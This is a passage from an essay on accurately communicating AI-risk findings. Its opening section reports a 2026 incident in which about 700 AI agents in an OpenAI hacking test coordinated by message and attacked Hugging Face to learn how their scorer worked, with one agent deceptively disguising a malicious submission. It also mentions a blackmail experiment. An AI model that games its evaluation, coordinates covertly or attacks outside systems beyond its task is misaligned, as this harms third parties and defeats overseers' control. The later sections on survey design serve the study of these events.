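The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case to follow because we can compare the retellings with a detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published the report on 26 August.

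OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an effort to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check.

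About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

The share of agents that joined in depends on which agents one counts:

| Share that took part | Out of which agents |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | The 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began |
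| About 58% | The roughly 1,200 that exchanged messages at some point |
| At most 3.5% | All the agents in the test, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 |

A writer could use the first row for an alarming headline or the last row for a reassuring one. The first row is the best guide to what agents did once they were in contact with the group. The last is a poor guide because most agents presumably never found the messages and so had no chance to join.

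The investigators admit that their account is a summary of summaries. They relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it disguised a malicious submission. OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say the report notes any important removals.

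*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reproduces the investigators' own thread on X. In the thread, the investigators keep the dates and say that OpenAI chose them. But they open with agents that developed a "universal cheat for ExploitGym", and readers new to the subject may not know that ExploitGym is a hacking test.

AFP's August 2026 headline, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, has the right number and attributes it, but leaves out the test. Fortune's headline that month, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also leaves out the test and adds "rogue". Many readers will take "rogue" to mean that the agents had abandoned their task, but the investigators describe agents breaking the rules to score well on it.

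*L'incident de piratage OpenAI & Hugging Face* (2026), a French document from mychromebook.fr, changes the number itself. It states that about 1,200 agents collaborated to hack Hugging Face, which is about 500 too many. The document names METR and Redwood Research at the top as the investigating organisations, so a reader could easily mistake it for their report and repeat the error with confidence.

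One of the investigators also published Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The author stresses that these are personal views. "METR says this may be our last warning" would be a catchy but false summary, because it presents one person's judgement as an organisation's finding.

Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added their own emphases. One criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators and then taking credit for an independent investigation. This is a fair complaint about access, but it doesn't show that any finding is wrong. Another asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour "virtuous agents". A clip about that agent alone would give a strange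 impression of the incident, because most of the agents in contact joined in.

Dismissals can also start from accurate facts. "It was only a test" correctly describes the agents' assignment, but the Hugging Face systems they attacked were real. In their written reasoning, the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. A sceptic would have a stronger case saying that the filters were off, that nearly all the agents were copies of an unreleased model, and that Hugging Face contained the attack itself.

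### What helps a claim survive

The best-supported measure is to put the caution in the headline and first two sentences of the press release, where Adams and colleagues placed their improved wording. In their randomised trial, the effect was small and clear only for headlines, but there was no sign of a downside. Press offices can also change their habits. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer overstated causal claims in releases after the earlier research had drawn attention to the problem. They compared releases over time and did not run an experiment, so something else that changed over those years could explain the drop.

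Another measure is to write one sentence that people can quote whole, with the condition inside it. The evidence for this is indirect. Separate statements about cause and effect rarely got from releases into the news. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that summaries which kept more of the original's key words lost less of their meaning in the later steps than equally accurate ones which paraphrased. For the Hugging Face attack, the sentence might be:

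> During an OpenAI security test in July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked another company's computers, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The sentence mentions the test at both the beginning and the end, so one mention will remain if an editor cuts either the first eight words or the end. If there is room, a second sentence can add that Hugging Face contained the attack.

Correction is harder. Jagiello and Hills's experiment suggests that sending people back to the original does more to correct the facts than to change the mood. Replacing a false explanation also helps more than only denying it. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that carelessly stored paint and gas had probably caused a warehouse fire. Many still relied on this after a correction, but fewer did when the correction supplied another cause. Explaining that the agents were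 trying to find out how the test scored them is therefore likely to work better than only saying that they weren't trying to escape.

A correction should also come quickly, while the people who saw the error are still paying attention, but a quick correction may be less complete. The report on the Hugging Face attack came out more than six weeks after the attack ended. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation can take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

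The investigators' experience shows how narrow an early statement would have to be. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but went back twice for more data and revised their report substantially each time. Until the third visit, they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages might refer to a phase of a project, but it belonged to an agent. An early statement could safely have said that OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company during a test, but the investigators needed the extra weeks to establish the number of agents and their motive.

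## Testing what people understood

Comparing a retelling with the original claim can show whether its wording is accurate, but not what people understood from it. A viewer can hear "in a simulated company" and still believe that a chatbot blackmailed a real boss. Finding out what viewers believe requires asking them, and the best-known evaluations of AI risk videos and talks measured something else.

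### Five different results

If a clip about the blackmail experiment starts playing on a million phones, it has a million views. Watch time is how long people leave it running. Belief is what they think about the danger afterwards, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is. Understanding is whether they could explain what the researchers did, under what conditions, and what follows from it. Action is anything they do as a result, such as writing to a politician.

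People can play a video, become frightened or sign a petition without understanding the explanation they were given. They may have left the video running while they cooked, misheard the claim that frightened them, or signed because a friend did.

Views and minutes watched appear automatically on a creator's dashboard, which is probably why people quote them so often. Percy, a director of interactive videos, points out that YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood anything. He tries to fill this gap in his workshop, *AI Basics*, by asking participants at the start and end how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it with the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to 40%. This is a change in belief, though Percy counts it as a change in understanding. A participant could give the more dramatic answer without being able to explain anything about AI.

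### A formula for viewer-minutes

A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used it to compare channels in roughly the way charity evaluators compare health programmes. Chen works at Manifund, which funds some of these videos, and Abramovitch helps to decide where its money goes. Their formula is:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*) / cost

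Views, length and share watched multiply to give the viewer-minutes. For channels that sent no data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average view covered 33% of the video. The cost includes a market wage for people who worked unpaid. The other three factors are ratings:

- *Qa* is the quality of the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more money or influence counts for more. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
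- *Qf* is fidelity, which combines how well the video conveys its message with how important that message is. The average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, scores 1. If a rater would swap four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.25.
- *Qm* is alignment of message. It is 1 if the video conveys exactly what the rater most wants people to hear, and −1 if it conveys the opposite.

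80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video in 2025 about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. The video cost about $126,000, including about $50,750 in direct spending and $75,200 in staff time. By December it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. People watched 29% of it on average, which implies a length of about 32.5 minutes.

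Multiplying 8.9 million by 32.5 and 0.29 gives about 84 million viewer-minutes, or 667 per dollar. In its retrospective, 80,000 Hours put the total cost nearer $160,000 because it counted staff time differently, which lowers the result to 525 per dollar.

The ratings can change the score much more than this, even when every rater uses the formula correctly. Abramovitch gave the channel 0.5 for fidelity. If the audience is rated 4 and the message's alignment 1, the video scores 667 × 4 × 0.5 × 1, or about 1,330 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. A less impressed rater who chose 2 for audience, 0.25 for fidelity and 0.5 for alignment would get about 167. Someone who wants AI companies to speed up could keep the original audience and fidelity ratings, set alignment at −1 and get about −1,330.

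80,000 Hours estimated that an hour spent watching the video was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. It said it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the video changed their behaviour.

### The Super Bowl comparison

Abramovitch and Chen compare the channels with a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, which costs $8 million and reaches 120 million viewers. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar, which they round to 8. Paying people the average world income to watch videos would buy about 10 per dollar. Before any adjustment for quality ratings, the AI 2027 video got about 89 times as many viewer-minutes per dollar as the advertisement.

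The comparison favours the advertisement by leaving out the cost of making one and assuming that everybody watches all 30 seconds. But it favours the videos in how it weights the advertisement's mostly American audience. Abramovitch and Chen triple the advertisement's score to 24 for this audience, while Abramovitch suggests in a comment that, going by income, an average American might count as about seven average people, which would raise the score to about 53. Both figures are below the 150 to 300 they give good AI safety channels.

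The larger problem is that an advertiser knows roughly how many people will watch the Super Bowl, while a video maker can't be nearly as sure of an audience. 80,000 Hours had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. With 50,000 views and the same watch time per view, the AI 2027 video would have received fewer than four viewer-minutes per dollar, half as many as the advertisement. The organization's next long video, about the chatbot Grok, cost about $174,000 and received around 144 viewer-minutes per dollar, roughly a quarter of the first video's figure when calculated the same way. That is still an excellent price for attention, but a funder should compare the Super Bowl with the average of many videos, including the failures.

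### How much rests on judgement

The creators in the ranking soon disputed it. Michaël Trazzi commented that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewer-minutes for his TikTok clips by a factor of ten and counted $24,000 in costs when his grant so far came to $8,000. His own figures raised his score from 18 to 389.

Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had sent him view counts but not minutes watched, so he had estimated the minutes. He defended the higher cost because Trazzi had worked for 13 weeks at $2,000 a week, even if he wasn't paid for all of them. Using that cost, Trazzi calculated 160. Better data can settle how many minutes people watched, but the gap between 160 and 389 comes largely from a disagreement about whether to count unpaid work.

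They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch's ratings for the TikTok clips multiplied to 0.1, and Trazzi's to 2. After Neel Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok deserved 0.9 for fidelity, Trazzi halved that rating, which reduced his product to 1, still ten times Abramovitch's. Robert Miles, whose videos were the standard for fidelity, thought the ranking had underestimated his cost-effectiveness more than twelvefold by overstating his funding and leaving out his videos on another channel.

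Other commenters objected to counting minutes at all. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour. The second option scores higher under the formula, because 240 million minutes is more than 200 million. Michael Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and the channel with the AI 2027 video came second with 36. Abramovitch responded by asking when anyone had last taken action because of a video of a minute or less.

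Neither measure directly tests whether viewers understood a technical claim. The formula accounts for understanding only through the fidelity score, which raters assign by watching the video themselves. Because they already know the subject, it is hard for them to notice what a newcomer would misunderstand.

### Counting emails instead

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposes measuring the actions viewers take instead of the minutes they watch. In one example, the YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video called *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which urged viewers to email their representatives through a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. ControlAI also worked with a larger channel, Rational Animations, on a video that got 1.4 million views. At the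 same rate, that video would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi believes, from talking to both organisations, that it produced far fewer than the smaller video did.

Trazzi attributes the difference to the request, since asking for emails was the purpose of the Siliconversations video. Counting actions is a sensible way to compare two campaigns with the same aim. But the action takes 17 seconds because people don't need to understand much to do it. Trazzi also concedes that counting actions might be short-sighted, because a video could be the first step in a career change that takes years.

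### What the Harvard survey measured

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes. Kestin raised objections, for instance that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

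Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

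| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The paper's summary reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%. This looks much bigger than a change of 6.4 points because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from one range's midpoint to the next.

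Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The increase was largest among people with a little familiarity, at 0.80.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. Another 40 people answered only the survey given before the talk. If some of them left early because the talk hadn't impressed them, the matched answers exaggerate the talk's effect.

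The survey also had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers because they saw the question twice, or because they felt they should agree with a speaker who was still in the room, although the survey was anonymous. Soares had an interest in the result as both the speaker and an author of the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments might have decided that they had known only "a little" before.

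Even with a control group, the survey would have measured persuasion rather than understanding. Its questions covered how likely people thought a catastrophe was, how confident they were and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Nobody had to explain why a system might resist shutdown or state one of Kestin's objections. A person who misheard the argument and panicked would have counted towards the increase, while someone who followed it and found a flaw would have counted against it. The two experts who lowered their estimates may have understood the discussion best, but we can't tell from the survey.

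Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people gained clarity. They could be right, but research on the easiness effect suggests that people can become more confident in their judgement without learning enough to justify that confidence.

Other tests have similar limits. *Paper summary* describes a study that surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw news articles and videos about AI risk, but gave everyone the same treatment. Two results from Wilson's pilot are about persuasion: 79% of people said three minutes of material had made them more concerned, and 80% became more supportive of federal AI rules.

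### A test with a comparison group

The 15-second scripts about the blackmail experiment would be easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch one of three videos of the same length. One group would hear the careful script, which mentions the simulated company and the comparison. Another would hear the careless script, which includes the phrase "every one turned to blackmail". The third would watch a video on an unrelated topic, such as how to store potatoes.

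The potato group shows how many people can answer correctly by guessing or from what they already know. The difference between that group's scores and the careful group's measures what the careful video taught. The difference between the careful and careless groups shows whether the conditions improved understanding enough to justify the extra words.

Participants should come from the video's intended audience and shouldn't see the questions before watching, because they would then listen for the answers. Random assignment makes an earlier survey unnecessary, since it makes the groups alike on average. Researchers should also let people swipe away, as they could in a real feed, and include those who do in the results. If confused viewers leave and aren't counted, the video will seem clearer than it is.

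The first question should be open. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is a useful model. It asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI, and counted those who named AI as aware. It also accepted "robots", so a person could be counted as aware after only seeing *Terminator*. A test of the blackmail video could ask, "What, if anything, have you heard about AI models and blackmail?" Graders who don't know which video a person watched could check the answer for the setting, the frequency and the comparison.

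### Catching both kinds of mistake

A viewer can misunderstand a claim by taking it as more alarming than it is or by dismissing it for a bad reason. If every wrong answer exaggerates the claim, the test will favor videos that leave people complacent. Each multiple-choice question therefore needs at least one wrong answer of each kind, along with "I don't know". The last question below is for the AI 2027 video.

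| Question | Correct answer | Overestimate | Wrongful dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the blackmail happen? | In a company that researchers simulated | In a real company | Nowhere, since the researchers only imagined it |
| How many of the 16 models tried it? | All of them, some of the time | All of them, every time | One faulty model |
| What happened without a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals? | No model tried blackmail | Most models still tried it | The researchers never checked |
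| What does the result show about everyday use? | Such behaviour is possible, but the test doesn't show how often it would happen | Most users will experience it | It could never happen outside a test |
| What is the timetable in *AI 2027* based on? | Its authors' judgement about one possible future | A calculation that most experts accept | Nothing, because it is pure fiction |

A critic of the AI 2027 video argued that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' own guesses, and asked whether people knew this by the time they finished watching. Asking a few hundred viewers could answer his question, which the video's likes and watch time can't do.

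Researchers should report separately how many people overestimate the danger and how many dismiss it. Suppose 60% of viewers answer correctly after each of two videos. After the first, 35% overestimate the danger and 5% dismiss it, and after the second these figures are reversed. Reporting only the share of correct answers would make the videos look equally good, although they mislead people in opposite directions.

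The answer key should satisfy both a safety researcher and a sceptic. They can agree that the company was simulated even if they disagree about what will happen to humanity. "Could people lose control of AI?" doesn't belong among the comprehension questions, because an answer marked wrong might just be a different opinion. Researchers can ask what people believe at the end, and see whether those who understood the claim became more worried, less worried or neither.

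Testers should also ask the same questions again after a week or a month, because an immediate test can't show which conditions viewers later forget. Delays like this are practical. Percy reports that researchers tested people six months after CPR training, and those who had learned from an interactive video he made did 29% better than those trained face to face.

### How many people to ask

The size of the test depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the proportions answering correctly in two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

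*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. Researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 people per group. A slightly stricter version gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target.

Smaller improvements take far more people to detect. A rise from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560 people per group, while a rise from 50% to 70% requires only about 90. If Kestin and Soares had randomly split their 89 people into two groups and asked a comprehension question, they would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 20 points.

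Three groups of 390 make 1,170 people. If a third might not return for the follow-up, the researchers need to start with 585 per group, or 1,755 in total. They should also choose one main question and one main comparison in advance, because with five questions and three groups, some difference is likely to look significant by chance.

Paying each person $2 to watch a 15-second clip would cost about $3,500. Paying them $10 each to watch a video as long as the one about AI 2027 would cost about $17,600, or 14% of the $126,000 that 80,000 Hours spent making that video. A creator with no budget could still show a draft to ten strangers and ask them the open question. Ten people are too few to measure a ten-point improvement, but if four of them think the company was real, the script needs revising.
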